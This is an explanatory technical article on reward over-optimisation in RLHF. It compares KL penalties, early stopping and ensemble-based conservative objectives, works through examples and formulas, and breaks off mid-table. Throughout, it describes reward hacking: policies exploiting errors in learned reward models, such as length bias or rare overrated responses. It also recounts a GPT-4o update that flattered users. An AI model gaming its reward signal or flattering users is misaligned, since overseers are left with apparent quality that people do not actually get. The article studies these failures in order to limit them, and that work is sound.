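# KL penalties and other conservative objectives compared with reward-model ensembles for limiting reward over-optimisation

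## What goes wrong when a model is trained against a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards responses that people prefer. Because no one can write a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, developers ask people to judge sample responses, train a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to raise the predicted score. The reward model only approximates human preference, so heavy optimisation against it eventually finds responses that it scores too highly. From then on, the score keeps rising while real quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

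### How comparisons become a reward

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible response y. Developers usually fine-tune it first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and keep a frozen copy of the result as the *reference policy*. They then collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask labellers which is better. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

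The reward model is typically a language model with a new output layer that yields a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of three points raises it to 95 per cent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the difference between two rewards as the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula.

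The predicted choices depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding the same constant to all of those scores leaves the predictions unchanged. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and developers set it by convention. For example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early language-model version of the method, rescaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses.

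### Two ways of using the reward

In the simpler method, *best-of-n*, the developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, without training the policy further. Raising n increases the optimisation pressure, but every answer requires n samples.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes the policy itself. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores the whole response, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. This cycle repeats thousands of times. Coste, Anwar and colleagues ran 3,000 PPO steps in most of their experiments for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Developers usually also subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the reference policy.

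### Why the score stops tracking quality

In the basic procedure, the labelled responses come from the policy before reinforcement learning. PPO then changes what the policy produces, so the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*). Its accuracy on held-out comparisons is weak evidence that it scores these new responses correctly, because those comparisons come from the old distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment, adds that the reward must stay reliable in the regions that optimisation moves the policy towards. Optimisation favours responses with very high scores, whether they score well because they are very good or because the reward model overrates them.

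Answer length is the standard example. If the longer answer is nearly always the better one in the labelled pairs, a reward model fitted to them will score length highly, and a policy trained on that score will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops being useful. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this sort by having labellers make small edits to improve summaries. When the edits also shortened the summary, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4 per cent of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

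The same team trained policies against an early reward model, from lightly to heavily optimised, and asked labellers to compare their summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse. Labellers preferred them less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with human preferences.

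*Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy earns more reward even on new prompts, but the higher reward no longer means progress towards the goal. A training run can therefore look healthy. Lambert's example is an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that left the model endorsing almost anything users told it. The reward came partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

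### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Experiments on over-optimisation need a scale for the distance between the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref. Nearly all use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

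Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, to which the reference policy gives 50 per cent each. After training, the policy gives A 90 per cent and B 10 per cent. The divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so KL divergence depends on their order, unlike an everyday distance. The average runs over the trained policy's responses, so a response that this policy hardly ever produces adds almost nothing, however common it was before training.

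For best-of-n, papers usually skip the measurement and use a formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The standard formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Many papers treated this as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample needs only two equally likely responses, with rewards 1 and 0. Best-of-n returns the worse response only when all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats for n = 4 and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula increases without limit as n grows. The gap arises because draws can repeat. When each response is so improbable that n draws almost never contain a duplicate, as tends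 to be true of long texts, the formula is close to exact. For short or near-deterministic answers, it can greatly overstate the divergence.

### The gold and proxy experiment

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work to stand in for true human preference. Most later experiments use the same design. The model's score is the *gold reward*. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The team kept 10 per cent of these pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whose scores are the *proxy reward*. They then optimised policies against a proxy alone, with best-of-n or PPO,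 and scored the output with both models. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of PPO runs, so the main curves show what happens without the penalty.

The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward rose at first, levelled off and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
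- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The β in these formulas is a fitted constant, unrelated to the KL coefficient (the weight of the KL penalty in training), which most papers also write as β. The values of α and β differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, α reflects how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not trust it near the origin.

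The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their gold reward peaked later and higher. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, as the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

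Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where features that used to accompany quality no longer do. Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equalled the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise were normally distributed, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the expected gold reward, though by less than the increase in the proxy score.

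KL divergence tracks reward smoothly within a single optimisation method, but equal KL does not mean equal optimisation across methods. PPO, for example, moves much further in KL than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward. A policy can also drift in ways that affect neither reward score, or change its behaviour sharply through a small, well-targeted shift.

The gold model is also correct only by assumption. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34, which looks like over-optimisation. But best-of-30,000 returned a remark about potholes damaging vehicles, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge. Single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages.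 Still, the set-up measures the gap between two models and misses any gap between the labels and what people want. Its labels are also cleaner than human ones. Coste and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75 per cent, so they repeated the design with a quarter of the labels flipped.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and the gain over the reference policy is at most proportional to the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the comparisons provide no information to guide further movement from the reference policy.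 They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance in peak gold reward. With noisy labels it fitted slightly less well, and for the smallest proxy log M itself fitted equally well.

In practice, the safe distance would grow very slowly with data, because the square root of log M rises by only about 40 per cent over that 500-fold increase in comparisons. The assumption of independent rewards limits how well this applies to real training, since real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones. The experiments are also limited, as they used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses to imitate KL-penalised training, but did not run PPO.

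A more direct remedy is to add the current policy's new responses to the reward model's training set. Wolf and colleagues did this for four rounds with small open models, restarting the policy from the supervised model each time. In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant they tried.

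### Two kinds of caution

A developer who cannot make the reward model accurate everywhere can limit how far the policy moves from the reference. A KL penalty does this by subtracting from the reward an amount that grows as the policy diverges from the reference. The rationale is that the reward is most reliable near the responses that people labelled. The penalty does not depend on whether the reward is accurate for a particular response. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place, and that a developer wants the policy to move away from the reference wherever the improvement is certain.

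The alternative is to lower the reward wherever it is uncertain and let the policy move freely elsewhere. A common measure of this uncertainty is the disagreement within an ensemble of reward models trained for the same task. The two approaches can be combined, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) presents the ensemble's penalty on uncertain responses as an addition to the KL penalty.

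Researchers use "conservative" in different ways. Coste and colleagues use "conservative optimization" for ensemble methods that take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement, but not for those that simply average the scores. Elsewhere, a conservative objective can mean one that penalises departures from the reference policy or the data, which requires only one reward model.

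## How does a KL penalty keep the policy near the reference?

A KL penalty changes the quantity that training maximises. Without the penalty, the policy π has to raise the average proxy reward. With it, the policy has to raise

average over y drawn from π of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference. At β = 0.1, moving 10 nats away subtracts one point, so the move increases the objective only if it raises the average score by more than one point. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of restraint, present in most RLHF implementations as of 2026.

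### The optimal policy

The objective has an exact solution. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own responses, so both terms fit into a single average:

average over y drawn from π of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β × average over y drawn from π of log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ]

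The product in the denominator would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Dividing each value by their total, Z(x), gives a distribution that does:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective now equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the KL divergence, which is smallest when π and π* are the same. The best policy under the penalty is therefore π*, which we get by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one.

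The penalty and the reward together determine how the odds between any two responses change. If one response scores one point higher than another, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the constant also enters Z(x) and cancels, but doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The same β = 0.1 in two papers may therefore restrain the policy by very different amounts if their reward models use different scales.

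If the reward has limits, so does the density ratio. Suppose that every score lies between −B and B. Then exp(r/β) lies between exp(−B/β) and exp(B/β), and so does Z(x), which is an average of such values under the reference policy. Dividing one by the other gives the bound that Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, uses:

exp(−2B/β) ≤ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ exp(2B/β)

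Kang also points out that the optimal policy only reweights responses the reference can already produce, so a response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability at the optimum. Neither guarantee is strong in practice, because language models give almost every string some small probability and the upper bound grows very quickly as β falls. With scores between −2.5 and 2.5, a response can become up to 148 times as likely at β = 1 and up to 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.5.

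### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, a starting belief about which responses are suitable. The factor exp(reward/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, the updated belief. Maximising the penalised objective is then the same as finding the policy closest to that posterior in KL divergence, which statisticians call variational inference. The smaller β is, the more strongly the reward counts as evidence.

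On the Bayesian reading, the penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from reward hacking, because it would happen even if the top response were the best one. A model that always returns the same continuation has lost the original model's variety and any information about how uncertain it is. The penalty prevents this collapse because it makes the training target a whole distribution of responses.

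Korbak and colleagues' account also separates two ways training can fail. The reward may be wrong, which makes the target distribution wrong, or the algorithm may fail to reach a correct target. Only a wrong reward can cause over-optimisation at the optimum itself, and a better optimiser makes that problem worse. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. They also mention that Jaques and colleagues called this objective "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017, before anyone applied it to large language models.

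### An example with three responses

Take a prompt with three possible responses. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 5, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The reward model is right about A and B, but it badly overrates C, a response so rare that labellers would probably never have seen it. The formula for π* gives these results:

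| β | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 2 | 47% | 52% | 1% | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 1.3 | 40% | 57% | 3% | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 33% | 59% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 0.75 | 21% | 52% | 27% | 1.88 | 0.25 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 12% | 86% | 4.42 | −0.75 | 5.60 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at about 0.54, near β = 1.3, and then drops below its starting level. At first, most of the gain comes from replacing A with B, which is a real improvement. But the weight on C grows as exp(5/β), much faster than the weight on B, which grows as exp(1/β). Once β falls below about 0.67, C is more likely than B, although it started 399 times less likely.

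The penalty reduces the damage from C but doesn't remove it. Even a policy that always returned C would have a KL divergence of only log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 3.5 points, less than the 5 points C gets. Other measures, such as the chi-squared divergence, give a much larger penalty for making a rare response common.

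Setting β too low also does more harm than setting it too high. At β = 2 the policy still obtains most of the available improvement, but at β = 0.5 it is much worse than the model it started from. A developer sees only the proxy column, which doesn't show where the true reward starts to fall.

### What an error in the reward costs

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the damage. They compare two optimal policies with the same β, one for the gold reward r* and one for the proxy. Write e for the error, the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The gold reward lost by using the proxy is

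covariance under π_ref of r* and g × (1 − w)

where

- g = exp(r*/β) / average of exp(r*/β) under π_ref
- w = exp(e/β) / average of exp(e/β) under the gold-optimal policy

The factor g is the density ratio of the gold-optimal policy to the reference. The factor w is the further distortion that the error introduces. It takes an exponential form because the optimum exponentiates the reward, which turns a sum into a product:

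exp(proxy/β) = exp(r*/β) × exp(e/β)

Training on the proxy is therefore equivalent to finding the gold-optimal policy, multiplying each response's probability by exp(e/β), and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. The expression simplifies to minus the covariance between the gold reward and w under the gold-optimal policy.

In the three-response example, the error is 0 for A and B and 6 for C. With β = 1, the optimal policy under the gold reward gives C a probability of 0.02 per cent and reaches a true reward of 0.64. The error multiplies C's weight by exp(6), or about 400, which lowers the true reward to 0.51, a loss of 0.13. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is exp(12), or about 163,000. The gold-optimal policy then reaches 0.83 and the proxy's policy gets −0.75, a loss of 1.58, which is about twelve times the loss at β = 1.

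The covariance also shows which errors matter. An error that is the same for every response does no harm. An error that exaggerates real differences in quality can even raise the true reward, because it acts like a smaller β. The harmful errors are those that overrate bad responses, and a few large ones can outweigh many small ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the effect of the error as growing exponentially as β falls. The multiplier does grow that way, but the loss cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst true rewards, which is 2 in the example.

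### How close training comes to the optimum

These formulas describe the policy that training aims for, and real algorithms may stop well short of it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how far short they stop, and proved that the optimal policy's gain in average reward equals β times the sum of KL(π* ‖ π_ref) and KL(π_ref ‖ π*). In the three-response example at β = 1, these divergences are 0.39 and 0.20 nats, and their sum matches the rise in proxy reward from 0.40 to 1.00, up to rounding. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference policy, the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as earlier experiments had reported.

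A developer can estimate this limit before any training by sampling responses from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(reward/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this with 10,000 samples per prompt, for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarises Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained for safety. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit at every KL divergence. PPO remained far below it, even after an extensive search over settings. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a related algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt, also remained far below it. A PPO run with a given β may therefore achieve less proxy reward than the formula predicts at the same KL divergence. The comparison used the reward that the policies were trained on, so it shows how efficiently each method raises that reward, but not which method produces better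 responses.

### Computing the penalty during training

Averaging over every possible response is infeasible, so training programs estimate the KL divergence from responses that the policy generates. In the procedure Lambert's textbook describes, the policy writes a response, and both the policy and the frozen reference assign a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) in it. Subtracting the reference's log probabilities from the policy's and adding up the differences gives the log density ratio for the whole response.

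Because the total is a sum over tokens, small changes accumulate. If the policy makes every token 5 per cent more likely than the reference does, the total reaches 4.9 nats after 100 tokens.

Because the penalty is a sum over tokens, the program can also apply it to each token separately. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), a study of RLHF that updates only a small set of added parameters, describes how the penalty turns the reward from a single number into a list with one entry per token. Each entry contains that token's share of the penalty, and the last entry usually also includes the reward model's score for the complete response. The entries therefore show where the policy departed from the reference, but only the reward model's score reflects whether the departure was worthwhile.

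There are two places to put the penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* subtracts it from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

PPO then treats the penalised reward like any other reward. The team used the penalty to encourage varied output and to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. In their tasks on writing style, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic. GRPO popularised the alternative of adding the penalty directly to the loss, which the training software differentiates to update the model. Training can differ considerably depending on whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss.

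### Estimates that give the wrong gradient

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare three ways of estimating the KL divergence from a sampled response. With ρ for the density ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), they are:

- the log ratio, log ρ
- the squared estimate, ½ (log ρ)²
- the variance-reduced estimate, log ρ + 1/ρ − 1

The two-response policy used earlier to illustrate KL divergence has probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, against 50 each in the reference, so the true divergence is 0.368 nats. The log ratio is 0.588 for the common response and −1.609 for the rare one, which average to 0.368 when weighted by the policy's probabilities. A single sample can therefore give a negative estimate, although the true divergence is never negative. The variance-reduced estimate is 0.143 for the common response and 2.391 for the rare one.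 It also averages to 0.368, and it never falls below zero. The squared estimate averages 0.285, so it is biased, but it tends to be accurate when the two policies are close.

The study of low-rank adaptation reports that AlpacaFarm, an open RLHF toolkit, more crudely replaces negative values with zero, which reduces the variance but biases the estimate. In the two-response example, this would raise the average from 0.368 to 0.529 nats.

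Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. A good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good estimate of this gradient. Changing the parameters alters both the log ratio of each response and how often the policy produces that response, but adding an estimate to the loss and differentiating it captures only the first effect. Tang and Munos show that differentiating the log ratio therefore gives a gradient that averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy. They also show that differentiating the squared estimate gives the correct gradient, even though the estimate is biased.

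The variance-reduced estimate is the one that GRPO uses in its loss. Its gradient belongs to KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. That penalty still pulls the policy towards the reference, but it leads to a different optimum when combined with a reward. Tang and Munos give the formula for a single choice:

π(y | x) = β π_ref(y | x) / (λ − r(x, y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If A, B and C in the earlier example were single tokens, this optimum at β = 1 would give C a probability of 78 per cent, compared with 8 per cent under the intended penalty. The true reward would be −0.68 instead of 0.51. The reason is that the swapped divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, so C counts for only one part in a thousand however common it becomes. Training might never reach such a point, since the policy has to sample C before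 it can reinforce it. But the calculation shows that the swap weakens the penalty in the situation where over-optimisation is most likely, a rare response with a high score.

Each token in a response affects which tokens follow, and therefore how much divergence accumulates later. Tang and Munos point out that a loss that handles each token separately leaves out this effect, even when it uses a correct gradient for each token. Weighting each token by the sum of the log ratios from that point to the end of the response fixes this. Putting the log ratio in the reward achieves the same thing, because reinforcement learning already credits each token with the rewards that come after it.

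In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training in the tests by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log ratio | Loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
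| Variance-reduced | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| Variance-reduced | Loss | That of the swapped divergence, token by token | Stable |

Of the two stable combinations, the log ratio in the reward produced better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on questions about physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the other subjects. Both combinations also stabilised asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses that slightly older versions of itself produced, although none of the four combinations gives a correct gradient there.

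These experiments provide little evidence about over-optimisation. The reward came from a program that compared the final answer with the known solution, so the policy had no learned reward to exploit, and smaller values of β gave better results. The experiments do show that two runs with the same nominal penalty can differ greatly because of how the software computes it. Anyone who concludes that a KL penalty failed to prevent over-optimisation therefore needs to check which penalty the training software applied.

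*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, gives a more accurate estimate by replacing the log ratio of the sampled token with the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. This removes the noise from sampling that token, and the paper derives an unbiased gradient estimate in the same way. The exact calculation takes more memory, because the program has to compare probabilities across the entire vocabulary at each step. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), Brown, Wells and colleagues regard PPO's treatment of the penalty as ad hoc and instead build the penalty into an algorithm that learns the value of each possible next token. Their method matched PPO on the penalised objective in summarisation and single-turn dialogue, and a language-model judge preferred its responses more often.

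### Adjusting β during training

A fixed β does not guarantee a fixed distance. The team behind *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β to reach it:

- error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2
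- new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

β rises when the policy has moved too far from the reference, which strengthens the penalty, and falls when the policy has stayed too close. No single update can change β by more than 2 per cent, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. In one test with a simulated labeller, the target KL divergence was 8 nats.

Fixing the distance this way makes runs comparable, but the developer still has to choose the target, and the right target depends on where the reward model stops being reliable. In the three-response example, it would be about 0.15 nats, the divergence at which the true reward peaks. The controller has no access to the true reward, so it would also enforce a target of 5 nats, and C would then dominate the policy's output.

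### Moving the reference

According to Lambert's textbook, developers can use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference instead of the frozen supervised model. Some replace the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, which resets the measured divergence to zero and lets training continue. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work by Bartoldson and colleagues in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

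The formula for the optimum shows what a reset does to the restraint. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds with the same reward, the policy is

π_k(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp(k × r(x, y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to" and π_ref is the original reference. This is the optimum for a single run with a coefficient of β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 in the three-response example would therefore end where one round at β = 0.5 does, with C at 86 per cent, although neither round would look reckless on its own.

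A moving reference makes more sense if the developer also retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses between rounds, but the reference can stay fixed even then. The procedure that Kang analyses refits the reward after each new comparison but always measures divergence from the original model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. The formula turns a reward into a policy, so a developer can also start with a policy and ask for which reward it would be optimal. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

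r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The obstacle is Z(x), a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference in rewards that the Bradley-Terry model uses. If y₁ is the preferred response and y₀ the rejected one, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is

P(y₁ preferred to y₀) = σ( β log( π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₀ | x) / π_ref(y₀ | x) ) )

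where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The DPO loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, averaged over the labelled pairs. Minimising it fits the policy to the comparisons directly, much as ordinary training would fit a reward model. The developer does not need a separate reward model, and the policy does not have to generate any responses during training. Kang notes that, with exact optimisation over policies that correspond to the allowed rewards, DPO yields the same policy as fitting a reward model and then maximising the penalised objective.

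The penalty is still present, though not as a separate term. Suppose labellers prefer y₁ to y₀ 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a one-point difference in reward. To match that preference at β = 1, the policy must make the odds of y₁ over y₀ 2.7 times the odds under the reference. At β = 0.1, it must make them about 22,000 times the reference odds. A small β therefore permits, and even requires, larger departures from the reference to fit the same labels.

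This form of the penalty doesn't limit how far the policy moves from the reference when every labeller prefers y₁, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios widens. The bound on the density ratio no longer applies, since it assumed a bounded reward and DPO's implied reward is unbounded. A larger β slows the movement but doesn't limit it, so the result depends on when training stops and how the model generalises between responses. Training a separate reward model on such labels also pushes its scores for the two responses apart, but once the model is frozen, its scores are finite and the bound holds again.

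The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, so a policy can reduce it by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses that no labeller has compared. Lambert's textbook describes a common correction, which adds a term that rewards the policy for giving the preferred response a high probability.

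## Does the penalty improve the result, or only stop training earlier?

A developer can also keep a policy near the reference by ending training early. The policy starts as a copy of the reference and moves away gradually, so a run stopped at a KL divergence of 5 nats ends as far from the reference as a penalised run that settles there. The penalty improves the result only if it yields a better policy at the same KL divergence. Researchers check this by plotting the reward-KL frontier, the highest reward that training reaches at each KL divergence, with and without the penalty.

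### What happened when Gao and colleagues varied β

Gao and colleagues tried several values of β in one set of PPO runs, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With no penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. With a large enough β, it levelled off. The curves of gold reward against KL divergence overlapped for different values of β. Penalised runs followed the same curve as unpenalised ones but stopped earlier along it, so the team describes the penalty's effect on gold reward as similar to early stopping.

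At a given divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalised runs but the same gold reward, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would conclude that the penalty had helped. The team left the penalty out of its other experiments because of this wider gap.

PPO restrains the policy even without an explicit KL penalty (β = 0). Its objective implicitly penalises divergence from a recent version of the policy, which limits each update and so slows the drift from the starting point. Gao and colleagues' experiment therefore compares PPO's built-in restraint with and without an added KL penalty. The built-in restraint appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they could not explain why.

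The team used mostly default PPO settings and warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to them. According to replies to readers under Leo Gao's forum summary of the paper, some other settings had not produced the overlap, although the team had also seen it in other environments. The team was less confident in this result than in the rest of the paper.

Readers of the post also asked whether early stopping and the penalty lead to the same policy. One pointed out that the proxy curves differ, so the two methods must produce different policies that the gold model scores equally. The same reader argued that the equivalence should fail when the proxy is very accurate, because a higher proxy reward per nat would then mean a higher gold reward per nat. A penalised run takes many more steps to reach the same divergence, and the guess offered in reply was that the policy uses the extra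 steps to exploit the proxy further. If so, the advantage in proxy reward would disappear once reward models became good enough.

Measuring how far an early-stopped policy is from a penalised policy at the same distance from the reference would directly test whether the two are equivalent, but the team did not have the data. Its narrower claim is that the gold curves overlap, so early stopping alone could reach any point on the frontier.

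### Two ways of drawing the frontier

One way to draw a frontier is to save checkpoints during a single run and plot the reward and KL divergence of each. The other is to train a separate policy to convergence for each value of β and plot only the end points. The two curves coincide if the single run passes through the penalised optima.

In one idealised case, the penalty only has the same effect as stopping training earlier. Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(η × r(x, y)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. After k steps from the reference policy, the policy is the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β = 1/(kη). Each further step gives the optimum for a smaller β, so stopping early gives exactly the policy that the corresponding penalty would have given.

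Ordinary policy-gradient training behaves differently, because a response affects the update in proportion to how often the policy produces it. The earlier example with responses A, B and C shows the consequence. C is the rare, bad response that the proxy scores at 5. Suppose the policy has one adjustable parameter per response and follows the exact gradient of the average proxy reward, with no penalty. C is so rare that it hardly changes at first, while probability moves from A to B. If training stops at 0.39 nats, the divergence of the penalised optimum at β = 1, the two policies look like this:

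| Policy at 0.39 nats | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
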